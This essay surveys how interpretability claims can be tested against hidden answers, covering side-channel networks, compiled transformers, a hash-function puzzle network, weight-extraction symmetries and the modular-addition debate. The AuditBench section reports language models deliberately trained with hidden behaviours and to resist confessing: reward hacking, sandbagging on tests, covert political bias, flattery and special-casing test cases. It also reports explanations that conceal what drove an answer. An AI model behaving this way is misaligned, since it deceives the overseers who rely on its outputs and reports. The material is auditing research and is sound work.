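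Both patterns make sense if one direction holds the Hamming weight of m and the other holds that of s ⊕ m. When both shares contain few 1s, or both contain many, combining them by exclusive-or usually gives a byte with few 1s. When one contains few and the other many, the result usually has many. This accounts for the diagonals. The chessboard follows from an exact rule:

HW(s) = HW(m) + HW(s ⊕ m) − 2 × (places where both shares have a 1)

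The last term is always even, so HW(s) is even whenever the two shares' weights add up to an even number. For example, the shares 00000111 and 00000101 have weights 3 and 2. Both have a 1 in the same two places, so s has a weight of 3 + 2 − 4 = 1, which matches s = 00000010.

### Reading the masks out of the network

Activation patching can test this explanation. If we overwrite one direction with the value it has when a share is zero, the network should behave as if that share were zero. Combining zero with the other share gives the other share, so the network's prediction for s should be the other share's Hamming weight.

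Karayalçin and colleagues did this for each direction in turn, using a value near a corner of the chessboard. The network rarely predicts a weight other than 3, 4 or 5, so they couldn't read the weights directly from its output. They ranked the traces by how strongly the output favoured high weights over low ones, then divided the ranking in the known proportions. Of the 256 possible byte values, one has a weight of 0, eight have a weight of 1, and so on. With 10,000 traces, the lowest 39 or so would get a weight of 0 and the next 312 a weight of 1.

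The result was an estimated Hamming weight for each share in every trace. These weights contain much less information than the masks themselves, since 70 of the 256 possible bytes have a weight of 4. Knowing the weight of a random byte gives about 2.5 of its 8 bits on average.

For ESHARD, Karayalçin and colleagues could compare the estimated weights with those of the real shares, and the two were distributed across the plot in closely matching patterns. They checked the CHES_CTF estimates less directly, by looking for when each set of estimated weights left a signal in the traces. One set's signal peaked early, when the chip would be loading the mask, and the other's peaked later, when the chip would be handling the masked S-box output.

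The CHES_CTF check is weaker than it looks, because the estimates, which the network computed from the traces, were bound to correlate with whichever points in the traces it relied on. The better evidence is that the correlations for the two sets of estimates peaked at different times, in the order a masked AES program would use the values.

ASCAD gave a worse result. The network had learned to use pairs of bits. A pair has four possible values, so a perfect plot would be a four-by-four grid, but the actual grid was three by three because two of the values looked almost the same in the traces. For the input bits, patching the layer where this grid appeared didn't work, and patching a similar grid in an earlier layer only partly worked. The estimated shares fell into two or three groups instead of four, and those for the input bits didn't combine to give the right answer. Karayalçin and colleagues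 conclude that the directions affect the network's output, but recovering these masks would take a better method.

The analysis also had several advantages. It required a successful attack, because Karayalçin and colleagues needed the recovered key byte to calculate s for each trace and find the patterns. They already knew that the ESHARD device leaks Hamming weights and strongly suspected that the CHES_CTF device does too. For CHES_CTF, they also tried several patched values and kept one that separated the traces clearly. A stricter test would resemble a security game, in which another team records traces from a new device, keeps the masks secret, and scores a single submitted list of weights.

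Even so, an explanation of a trained network's activations led to estimates that were in neither the training labels nor the network's normal output, and for one device they matched the true values. Because a device often uses the same mask for several key bytes, an attacker who has broken one byte could also use these estimates to break the others more easily.

### Programs hidden in weights

Most networks have nothing like a mask, so researchers who want a known answer usually have to build one in. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so researchers can test their tools on a network they fully understand.

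When a transformer is compiled from a program, the program is the hidden answer. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled them into transformers. They then trained another transformer to work out the program from the weights. On 1,000 new programs, it reproduced 26% exactly, and 73% of its answers computed the same function as the original. In one pair of equivalent programs, one took the absolute value of a number where the other replaced negative numbers with zero, which gave the same result because the number was never negative.

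The decompiler is unlikely to have matched a whole program by luck, but it was trained on half a million examples from the same compiler. Compiled weights are mostly zeros, while ordinary training produces dense, irregular weights. The decompiler also had about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiled. Its output could also be hard to understand, since Thurnherr and Riesen found that a person could need several minutes to work out what even a short program does.

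Researchers can also plant an algorithm by training a network to follow it. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 transformers to follow known circuits, 85 from compiled programs and one from a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. During training, they replaced a value in the known algorithm with its value for another input, made the matching replacement in the network, and penalised the network if the two outputs differed. To discourage the network from computing part of the answer outside the circuit, they also replaced values in the components there and penalised any change in the output.

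They used 16 of these networks to compare methods that search for circuits automatically. One method, ACDC, tests connections by intervening on them, while another, subnetwork probing, uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes. An earlier comparison, based partly on circuits that people had found by hand, had not clearly shown which was better. Hand-found circuits are a poor basis for comparison because a method that disagrees with them might be right. On the planted circuits, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004), and a randomly chosen ACDC score would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing score about 74% of the time.

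The planted circuits also have problems. Gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because Gupta and colleagues had trained the networks until they passed every check perfectly. The small gradients could explain why some gradient methods did badly. If so, the ranking might not hold for ordinary networks. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some components outside the circuits also affected the output. They admit that the planted circuits may therefore "not be entirely true", although many researchers consider setting activations to zero an unreliable test.

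A test can also hide only the task. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, published two trained networks and asked people to work out the rule behind their training labels. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* reports solutions to both, of which the first was confirmed. But that rule is how the designer defined the task, and a network can learn a different rule that gives the same labels on most inputs.

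### A hash function in a puzzle

The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and asked people to find out what it did. The network accepts text and outputs 0 for almost every input. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network* describes how a student named Alex solved the puzzle.

Alex began with the last two layers. The weights were all whole numbers, so somebody had evidently designed the network by hand. For each of 16 bytes, these layers compare a computed value v with a stored value x by calculating

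ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1)

This is 1 if v equals x and 0 if v is any other whole number. Extraction attacks use the same kind of calculation to detect a kink. The network adds up the 16 results and subtracts 15, so the output is above zero only if every byte matches.

Alex next had to find which text would produce the 16 stored bytes. He turned the network into a system of equations and merged neurons that did the same thing, which cut about 2 million nodes to 75,000. Further simplification left 20,000 yes-or-no variables, but the solver made no more progress.

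Alex then thought about the puzzle's designer, much as Yona advises reverse engineers to think about the programmer. A good puzzle would need a function that is hard to reverse, such as a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. The layer widths went through the same cycle 32 times, which suggested a hash function that works in repeated blocks. Alex entered some texts, calculated their hashes with several common functions, and compared these with the activations near the end of the network. The activations matched the MD5 hashes.

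The 16 stored bytes were therefore the MD5 hash of the secret text, and hints in the puzzle suggested that this text was two English words. Alex had already tried the 100 million pairs of the 10,000 most common words without success. A longer word list contained the answer.

Meanwhile, Alex had noticed that the network gives the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. Alex matched neurons to the variables in MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of these texts incorrectly. Jane Street had not known about the error. Although the designers had built every weight themselves, their description of the network was wrong for some inputs.

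### Hidden behaviours in language models

In an auditing game, one team trains a language model to have a hidden behaviour and other people try to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

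Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because people who know the answer can't play again. Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the investigator instead. They trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

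The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways. They trained the model on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and combined each kind of data with both a milder and a stricter method of training the model not to confess. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any was right. The agent had 16 attempts at each model with each tool.

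With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box:

| Tool | Success |
|---|---|
| The model continues pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| The agent dictates the start of the model's answer | 51.6% |

These figures depend on a second AI model that wrote many varied prompts for each tool. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same tools did no better than ordinary chat.

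Tools that read or changed the model's activations were less successful. One of them pushed the activations in a direction associated with honesty, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The altered models often produced confessions to misbehaviour that nobody had planted, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

AuditBench is a looser test than a security game because the agent has ten guesses and a language model decides what counts as a match. To find how many successes to expect by chance, one could give the agent an unaltered Llama and count how often one of its ten guesses matches a given behaviour. The answers are also public and fixed, so a future AI investigator might have been trained on them. The challenger in a cipher's security game avoids this problem by drawing a new key, but planting a new behaviour requires training another model.

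The tests also differ in who knew the answer and whether anyone needed to look inside the network to find it:

| Hidden answer | Who knew it | Could someone find it without looking inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamming weights of the AES shares (Karayalçin and colleagues) | The publishers of the traces, at least for ESHARD and ASCAD | Possibly, since an earlier method extracted masks from one particular device, under stronger assumptions |
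| Compiled program (Thurnherr and Riesen) | The researchers who generated it | Sometimes, perhaps, but the study didn't test this |
| Trained-in circuit (Gupta and colleagues) | Anyone who downloads the networks | No, because different circuits can give the same outputs |
| MD5 and the two words (Jane Street) | The designers | Hardly, because the output is almost always 0 |
| Planted behaviour (Sheshadri and colleagues) | The team that trained the models | Yes, and more often than with tools that use activations |

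### Are planted answers like learned ones?

Researchers can't be sure what a network has learned if they train it in the ordinary way. They can plant a known answer by forcing the network to learn something in particular, but the result may be unlike anything that ordinary training produces, and it may be easier to find.

AuditBench provides some evidence of how much this matters. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models trained on documents with milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with stricter training. Tools that use activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training, so someone who tested only the easiest models would have recommended these tools.

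The best tool may also have benefited from how the answers were planted. Continuing raw text revealed more than 80% of the behaviours in models trained on documents, probably because those models had learned to produce similar text. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training for one narrow purpose changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. A behaviour that arose by accident might be more spread out and harder to find.

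Researchers can reduce the problem by planting answers in several ways and reporting the results for each separately. Gupta and colleagues also argue that a method that fails on their tiny networks can't be trusted on large ones. This is plausible in general, but the small gradients in their networks show that a method can also fail because of how researchers planted the answer.

The masked AES study largely avoids the dilemma, because its networks learned in the ordinary way and the hidden numbers came from the chip. Other tasks could provide hidden answers. Suppose a network learns to recognise words in recordings of two people talking at once. If someone else keeps the separate recordings, an interpretability researcher could try to work out from the activations what each person said. Karayalçin and colleagues caution, however, that their networks needed only a few features and learned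 them in one or two steps. Large language models are much more complicated.

### Right answers without understanding

Someone can also find the hidden answer without understanding the network. Alex identified MD5 by guessing what a puzzle designer would do, before tracing how any neuron helped compute it. The AuditBench agent did best with tools that revealed nothing about the model's internal workings.

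This is no drawback if the purpose is to discover a dangerous behaviour. But a test of an explanation needs an answer that is hard to get in any other way, and it helps to give black-box investigators the same task and resources. One of the AuditBench behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation. On the easiest version of this model, the agent found the behaviour once in 16 attempts with chat alone, eight times with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 times with each of two black-box tools. Without the black-box results, the sparse autoencoder would have looked like a clear success for interpretability.

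Investigators can also show that they understand more than the answer. Jane Street's network computes MD5, except that it outputs the wrong hash for long texts, so someone who had only guessed MD5 would have predicted those outputs incorrectly. Alex's account of the individual neurons explained where the error came from and what the network would output instead.

An investigator can also have the right evidence and still not reach the answer. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder pointed to features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. Similarly, most models that failed to break a scheme in CryptanalysisBench had found the right weakness but ran out of time before they had a working script. When Fluri and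 colleagues gave Mythos 5 sixteen hours instead of two, it broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42. Finding a hidden answer is therefore strong evidence that a method works, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence that the method doesn't.

### Behaviour without a short key

The most serious objection is that most of what a language model does has no short hidden answer. The explanation of how GPT-2 small completes the sentence about Mary and John, for example, consists of many claims about 26 attention heads. Some of these claims could be right and others wrong, whereas a key is right or wrong as a whole.

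Tests with hidden answers can still help us choose between methods. A method that finds most planted circuits deserves more trust on an unfamiliar network than one that finds few, provided that the planted circuits resemble natural ones. Nobody knows how closely they do. Sheshadri and colleagues make the same point about their four ways of planting behaviours, and recommend testing tools on many kinds of model because we can't tell which kind future models will most resemble.

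Natural behaviour can also provide smaller hidden answers, because nobody knows the result of an experiment before running it. A researcher could predict whether each of 20 new patches will change GPT-2's choice of name, and someone else could then run them. If each patch had about an even chance of changing the choice, independently of the others, the rule of 17 out of 20 would work as it does in a security game. A correct key decrypts every message, but 20 correct predictions would support only the parts of the explanation that they depend on.

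## When two descriptions of a network count as the same

A recovered AES key is correct only if every bit matches the original. We can't judge recovered weights that way, because many different sets of weights define exactly the same function. Anyone who claims to have recovered or explained a network therefore has to state which differences they ignore.

### Changes that no output reveals

Canales-Martínez and colleagues list several changes to a fully connected ReLU network that no black-box attack can detect:

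- putting the neurons of a layer in a different order
- multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- merging two neurons that have the same incoming weights and biases
- removing a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero

A layer of 256 neurons can be ordered in more than 10⁵⁰⁶ ways, and an attacker who returns any of these orders has succeeded. In mathematical terms, the attack recovers the network "up to" reordering and rescaling. Networks that differ only in these ways form an equivalence class, and an attacker can identify only the class from the outputs.

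Attention heads leave even more undetermined, because the query and key matrices that calculate relevance affect the output only through their product. In one dimension, a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 have the same effect as 6 and 1, or −2 and −3. The two matrices that determine what the head copies also matter only as a product. In the largest blocks that Zheng and colleagues attacked, each of the eight heads had a width of 32. Inserting any invertible 32-by-32 matrix and its inverse between the two factors of either product leaves that product unchanged, so each head has 2 × 32² = 2,048 undetermined degrees of freedom. The eight heads together have 16,384, or about 6% of the number of weights in the attention layer.

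Zheng and colleagues therefore try to recover what they call effective parameters instead of the original matrices. Each head has one combined matrix for relevance and another for what the head copies. They recover these up to the order of the heads. They also exclude neurons that never switch between on and off for any input the attacker may submit, because such neurons have no unique weights. Whether two networks count as the same thus depends partly on the permitted inputs.

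These symmetries also matter to interpretability researchers, even though they have the weights. Suppose a researcher reports that a neuron has unusually large incoming weights. Dividing those weights by ten and multiplying the outgoing ones by ten would leave the network's behaviour unchanged, so the size of the incoming weights reveals little about what the neuron contributes. It might still reveal something about training, which often penalises large weights. The product of an incoming and an outgoing weight is safer to interpret because rescaling doesn't change it.

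### Nearly the same function

Rounding errors prevent even a very good copy from matching perfectly. Carlini and colleagues allow for this with two numbers. Networks f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if, for a random input x from S,

P(|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of inputs. If δ is 0, they differ by at most ε on every input.

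Even when δ is tiny, the error can be large on the inputs it excludes. Carlini and colleagues give figures for an earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding on a network with 210 parameters. The copy was accurate to about 0.0008 on all but the worst billionth of inputs, but only to about 0.09 across all inputs.

The choice of S also matters. For the network that recognises digits, S contains every possible grid of 784 brightness values, nearly all of which look like static. Pictures of digits make up far less than a billionth of S, so a copy could be wrong on every digit and still pass with δ = 10⁻⁹. The worst-case figure for δ = 0 rules this out.

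Interpretability researchers usually judge circuits by averages over a set of test inputs. Méloux and colleagues define circuit error as the share of inputs on which the circuit and the full model disagree, which is δ with ε set to 0. Other scores are harder to translate into ε and δ. The 87% figure for the indirect-object circuit compares two average logit differences, so errors in opposite directions can cancel.

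Suppose a network blocks some payments, and a researcher describes it as blocking every payment above £10,000. The description is right about 9,900 of 10,000 test payments. The other 100 are large payments from one particular account, which the network always lets through. An auditor would most want to know about this exception, and the description omits it. The description is (0, 0.01)-equivalent to the network, but it fails if the auditor requires δ = 0.

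Averages can also make very different failures look the same. Being off by 0.01 on every input gives the same average error as being off by 1 on 1% of inputs and exactly right on the rest. Functional equivalence distinguishes these cases as (0.01, 0) and (0, 0.01).

### Many explanations of one small network

Even a perfect match between outputs doesn't determine how a network works. XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two input bits is 1, is simple enough to show this. Here are two ReLU networks that compute it:

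counting network: max(0, a + b) − 2·max(0, a + b − 1)

comparing network: max(0, a − b) + max(0, b − a)

The counting network adds the bits and subtracts 2 if both are 1. The comparing network checks whether either bit is larger than the other. Both give the same output for all four possible inputs.

Méloux and colleagues investigated whether the usual tests of an explanation would single out one account of a network trained to compute XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough for them to try every circuit. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly when run on their own. For each circuit, they looked for ways to assign every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. They found an average of 536 such interpretations per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

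They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 such matches, with some for each algorithm.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. In a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

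These counts may overstate the problem for more complicated tasks. XOR has only four inputs, so requiring an explanation to agree with the network on all of them is a weak test. The number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on up to four logic gates at once. Their circuit test also doesn't check whether the full network relies on the circuit. Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in connections that contribute nothing, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest or sparsest explanation still left more than one. They also question whether researchers need a unique explanation, since several could be equally good for predicting or controlling a network.

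### Maps that do the work themselves

The tests that start from an algorithm need a map between its steps and the network's activations. An unrestricted map can match any algorithm to any network because the map can carry out the algorithm itself, leaving the network only to pass on the result. Two of the assumptions in Sutter and colleagues' proof show how. The first is that different inputs always produce different activations in each layer, so a flexible enough map can identify the input and look up the value that any step of any algorithm would have. The second is that, for every possible output, some activations in each layer lead to it, so when a researcher changes a step of the algorithm, the map can write in whatever activations produce the required output.

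In practice, the map is itself a small network that researchers train. Sutter and colleagues tried this on a task with two pairs of vectors, in which the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm compares the vectors in each pair and then compares the two results. With linear maps, this algorithm fitted the early layers of a trained network much better than the third, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With nonlinear maps, the fit was nearly perfect in every layer. With the most complex maps, the algorithm correctly predicted the effect of more than 80% of interventions on untrained networks, compared with about half for guessing.

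They saw the same thing in language models. On the indirect-object task, an eight-layer map fitted a 410-million-parameter Pythia model almost perfectly throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

The proof shows only that a suitable map exists, and finding it from limited data may be impossible. One of the three algorithms for the four-vector task never got much above 50% with any map Sutter and colleagues tried, although they suspect a larger map would have succeeded. Still, the claim that a network implements an algorithm has no definite meaning until the researcher states which maps they allow.

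### Clock or pizza?

A dispute about modular addition shows how hard it can be to decide whether two explanations are the same. The task is to add two whole numbers from 0 to 58, starting again from 0 after 58, so 40 + 30 = 11. Trained networks typically arrange the 59 numbers around one or more circles.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a network can add two numbers represented as points on a circle. In the clock algorithm, the network adds the angles of the two numbers to get the point on the circle that represents the answer. This requires multiplication, which attention can perform. In the pizza algorithm, the network averages the two points to get a point inside the circle, and the line through the centre and that point determines the answer. On a clock face, for example, 1 + 3 and 6 + 10 both make 4, and the average of each pair lies on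 the line between 2 and 8.

The pizza algorithm has trouble with pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the clock face. The average of the positions of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the average for 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Networks avoid this problem by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair opposite on one circle is closer together on another.

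We can also see the difference in the score that each algorithm gives a possible answer c. If w is the angle between one number and the next, the scores for one circle are

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Only the pizza score depends on how far apart a and b are.

Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention they had fixed to treat both numbers equally. On a scale where 1 means the distance between a and b has no effect on the score of the right answer, the ordinary network got 0.85 and the fixed-attention network 0.17. When they kept one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%. They concluded that the fixed-attention network used the pizza algorithm and the ordinary one the clock algorithm.

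*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are two versions of one algorithm. It compares the algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that any number from 0 to 90 can be identified from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. If the first remainder is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the second is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. A prime such as 59 can't be split into smaller factors like this, but each circle narrows the answer down to a rough set of candidates, and a few circles together leave only one.

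To test this account, McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with simple combinations of sine waves. The networks had one to four layers and used either kind of attention, and they usually lost no accuracy. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that the circuits differ in detail. They use "abstract algorithm" to mean a template that can be implemented in different ways, just as programmers can write the same search method with different data structures.

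Several of the same researchers later went further and argued, in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), that the clock algorithm doesn't arise naturally in training at all. In a network that Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the clock, they found that the inputs to a group of neurons formed a filled disc, as expected under the pizza algorithm. They also trained 703 networks of each design and recorded which pair of numbers activated each neuron most strongly. The results for ordinary and fixed attention were only 0.03 apart on a standard measure of statistical distance. Both were 0.17 to 0.20 away from the results for a design that receives the two numbers side by side instead of adding them.

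Their tables are less clear-cut than their conclusion. One of the measures Zhong and colleagues used compares how the output responds to small changes in a and in b. On this measure, ordinary and fixed attention were 0.78 apart. This was the smallest gap between any two designs, but the table still labels it a very strong difference. Every difference in the tables was also statistically significant, but each comparison used thousands of samples, enough to make even a trivial difference significant.

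### One explanation or two

The answer depends on what we require to match:

| What has to match | Are the clock and pizza networks the same? |
|---|---|
| The answer to every sum | Yes |
| The scores of all possible answers | No, because only the pizza scores depend on the distance between a and b |
| The abstract template | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The geometry of the inputs to the first layer of neurons | Nearly, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |

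Much of the disagreement therefore comes from using different standards. But whether the ordinary network adds angles before its neurons or only averages points is a factual question that doesn't depend on the standard. The disc in the published network is good evidence for averaging. However, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found that some neurons in ordinary-attention networks respond partly to a + b itself, so attention seems to do a little of what the clock algorithm requires.

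Even "the pizza algorithm" may cover several mechanisms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked one step, in which the neurons double an angle, only by testing every input. Two networks that both use the pizza algorithm might therefore do that step in different ways.

Computer scientists have the same difficulty with ordinary programs. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* says that whether two programs are essentially the same is a subjective decision. One extreme is to count every program as its own algorithm, and the other is to count all programs with the same outputs as one algorithm, even quicksort and mergesort, which sort a list in different ways. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no way of grouping programs into equivalence classes captures what people mean by an algorithm. If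 this is right, researchers have to choose a standard that suits their purpose.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They can test whether two models share an explanation before anyone has explained either model. To do this, they alter the parts of a model that don't affect the task, which produces variants with the same explanation. If two models share an explanation, a variant of one should resemble the other model about as often as it resembles its own original.

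They first tried this on 600 transformers based on six hand-written programs, each of which checks whether a list contains every number from 1 to 10. Four programs sort the list and two count. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another and 0.01 to the counting programs. On the indirect-object task, similarity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. Researchers could run the same test on the clock and pizza networks. They would still have to choose a level of detail, because Sun and Toneva found that definitions of equivalence fail when they don't depend on one.

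### Naming the interventions

People who extract networks avoid most of this argument by stating in advance which differences from the original they will allow. Interpretability researchers could do something similar, for example by claiming to describe a circuit up to the order of its heads, on prompts of a certain form, with outputs accurate to within 0.1.

A sceptic could object that such a claim ignores how networks compute their outputs, which is what mechanistic interpretability exists to study. The counting and comparing networks have the same outputs but compute them differently.

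Fefferman's proof mostly rules out such a difference between sigmoid networks that agree on every possible input. The counting and comparing networks agree when a and b are whole bits, but if both are 0.5, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. An ordinary interface to a language model accepts only whole words, with no equivalent of 0.5, so two models could agree on every possible text and still work differently inside.

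In that case, the researcher has to name an intervention that would reveal the difference, because if no intervention could separate two networks, it would be hard to say what "computes differently" meant. If we remove the a + b neuron from the counting network, it gets three of the four inputs wrong, all except 0 and 0. Removing either neuron from the comparing network makes it get only one wrong, so renumbering the neurons can't make the networks match. They are therefore equivalent on the four inputs, but not once we also compare them with single neurons removed.

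*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network's output as depending on both an input x and an intervention i, such as setting a neuron to zero or patching in its value from another run. We can extend functional equivalence in the same way:

P(|f(x, i) − g(x, i)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here x and i are drawn at random from sets the researcher specifies. If g is an explanation instead of a second network, the researcher must also specify which change to g corresponds to each intervention. If any correspondence were allowed, almost any explanation could pass.

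Zhong and colleagues compared the networks under a specific intervention, restricting each one to a single circle. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero at certain distances between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance. The two networks are therefore not equivalent under that intervention, even if they share an abstract algorithm and have nearly the same geometry in their first layer.

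A claim that two networks are equivalent can be uninformative even if it names the equivalence class. All networks that add correctly are equivalent if only their answers have to match, and almost none are if every weight has to match. The class that McCracken and colleagues propose is broad, but it would probably exclude a network that had memorised all 3,481 sums, because memorising them doesn't require neurons to follow sine waves.

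## Stating interpretability claims so that others can refute them

When researchers state which inputs and interventions an explanation covers and which errors it allows, others can try to refute it. Cryptographers expect every new design to come with a similarly specific claim.

### How cryptographers invite attack

Designers of a new cipher publish a claim about what attackers can't do. For AES-128, the claim is roughly that nobody who can choose plaintexts and see the ciphertexts will find the key with much less work than trying 2¹²⁸ keys. Anyone can tell from this claim what would refute it. Outsiders have a good reason to try, because breaking a well-known design makes a cryptanalyst's reputation. Each failed attack adds a little confidence, provided the people who attempted it were competent and tried hard. A single successful attack can lead designers to abandon a scheme, as when HAWK's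 designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published its attack.

Defences against weight extraction have started to go through the same process. One proposed defence changes how developers train a network to prevent extraction, but a paper published in November 2026 broke it. Attackers can also now extract weights using only output labels, which they couldn't do in 2020. Claiming that a defence stops the known attacks is much weaker than what cryptographers claim for AES, which is that it also resists attacks nobody has thought of yet.

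### Four proposals from 2026

Interpretability has no such custom, although several papers from 2026 propose parts of one. The simplest proposal is that researchers state their assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, borrow this from econometrics, where anyone who claims that a policy caused an effect has to state the conditions under which the data would support that conclusion. For example, a researcher might use activation patching to argue that certain heads cause a behaviour. This argument depends on three assumptions that a large patching effect doesn't establish: that these heads include every pathway involved, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

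Under this proposal, authors would state in the abstract whether a claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. They would list their assumptions in a numbered section and, for each one, give a test, an estimate of how the conclusions would change if it were false, or a description of the finding that would count against it.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, and none had a section devoted to its assumptions. Six discussed their assumptions in part and four didn't state any. Five treated a measure of success, such as how faithfully a circuit reproduces the model, as if it established the cause, and three more came close. As a result, researchers attributed behaviour to individual features of sparse autoencoders as though there were one correct set of features. Leask and colleagues then found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one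 trained on the same data.

The audit probably makes the field look worse than it is. One person coded all ten papers, and the results list no falsifiability test for the indirect-object circuit study, even though Wang and colleagues correctly predicted which extra sentences would cause errors. They also looked for cases that would show their circuit to be incomplete, and reported the ones they found. Lin and Liu extended the audit to 30 papers and again found no section on assumptions, but the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would have missed any such section in the main text.

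Lin and Liu apply their rule only to papers that use causal language, which is their reply to the objection that interpretability is engineering and not causal science. Researchers already rely on these assumptions whenever they intervene on a network, which is a reason to disclose them formally even though some may find that premature. Authors may still fill the section with boilerplate, and Lin and Liu can only ask reviewers to look for real tests.

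*What Would Falsify It?* shows how demanding such a test can be. It tests whether a language model explaining its answer uses the information that produced the answer or just makes up a plausible story. The experiment adds a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that a domain expert chose a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models' explanations attributed the answer to the expert for at most 1.8% of questions in three of the four models tested, and for 6.4% in the fourth.

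The cue might still influence the explanation without appearing in it. To find out, the experiment looks for a direction in the activations that encodes the cue, edits the activations along it, and measures the effect on the explanation. The effect counts only if it exceeds that of a control:

specificity = effect of editing the cue's direction − effect of editing the control direction

The control comes from the same fitting procedure and acts at the same place in the network, but contains no information about which option the expert supposedly chose.

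In the strongest case, the direction predicted the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95), and editing it had a larger effect than editing a comparable random direction. But editing a direction fitted to scrambled cue labels produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect had little to do with the cue. The fourth model passed on one measure, but the edits along the real and control directions differed in size, which could also explain the result.

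The experiment's methods and decision rules were fixed in advance, and each set of test data was used once, which prevents a researcher from trying variant after variant until one passes. If a direction fails its control, the paper concludes only that the cue's influence is "not established", because the cue could work through a pathway that nobody tested. The standard can therefore discredit the evidence for a mechanism but, despite the paper's title, can't show that the mechanism doesn't exist.

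Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Such explanations could help evaluate models by exposing faulty reasoning behind answers that look right. Their main example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a gender. Suppose a neuron that leads to the masculine form is active for every doctor in the training texts, and all those doctors are men. The neuron might detect doctors, which would suggest bias, or it might detect men. Both explanations fit the training texts equally well, but only the first predicts that the neuron will be active for a woman who is a doctor.

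Lee and colleagues grade four kinds of method against their criteria, and none clearly meets all three:

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models, which have to use concepts that experts chose | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

These grades are judgements, and activation patching isn't among the methods. Lee and colleagues cite evidence for some of the grades. For instance, an autoencoder feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, failed to carry over to ordinary web text. They also suggest predicting failures from the geometry of a model's activations, but admit that several geometric changes can fit the same pattern of failures.

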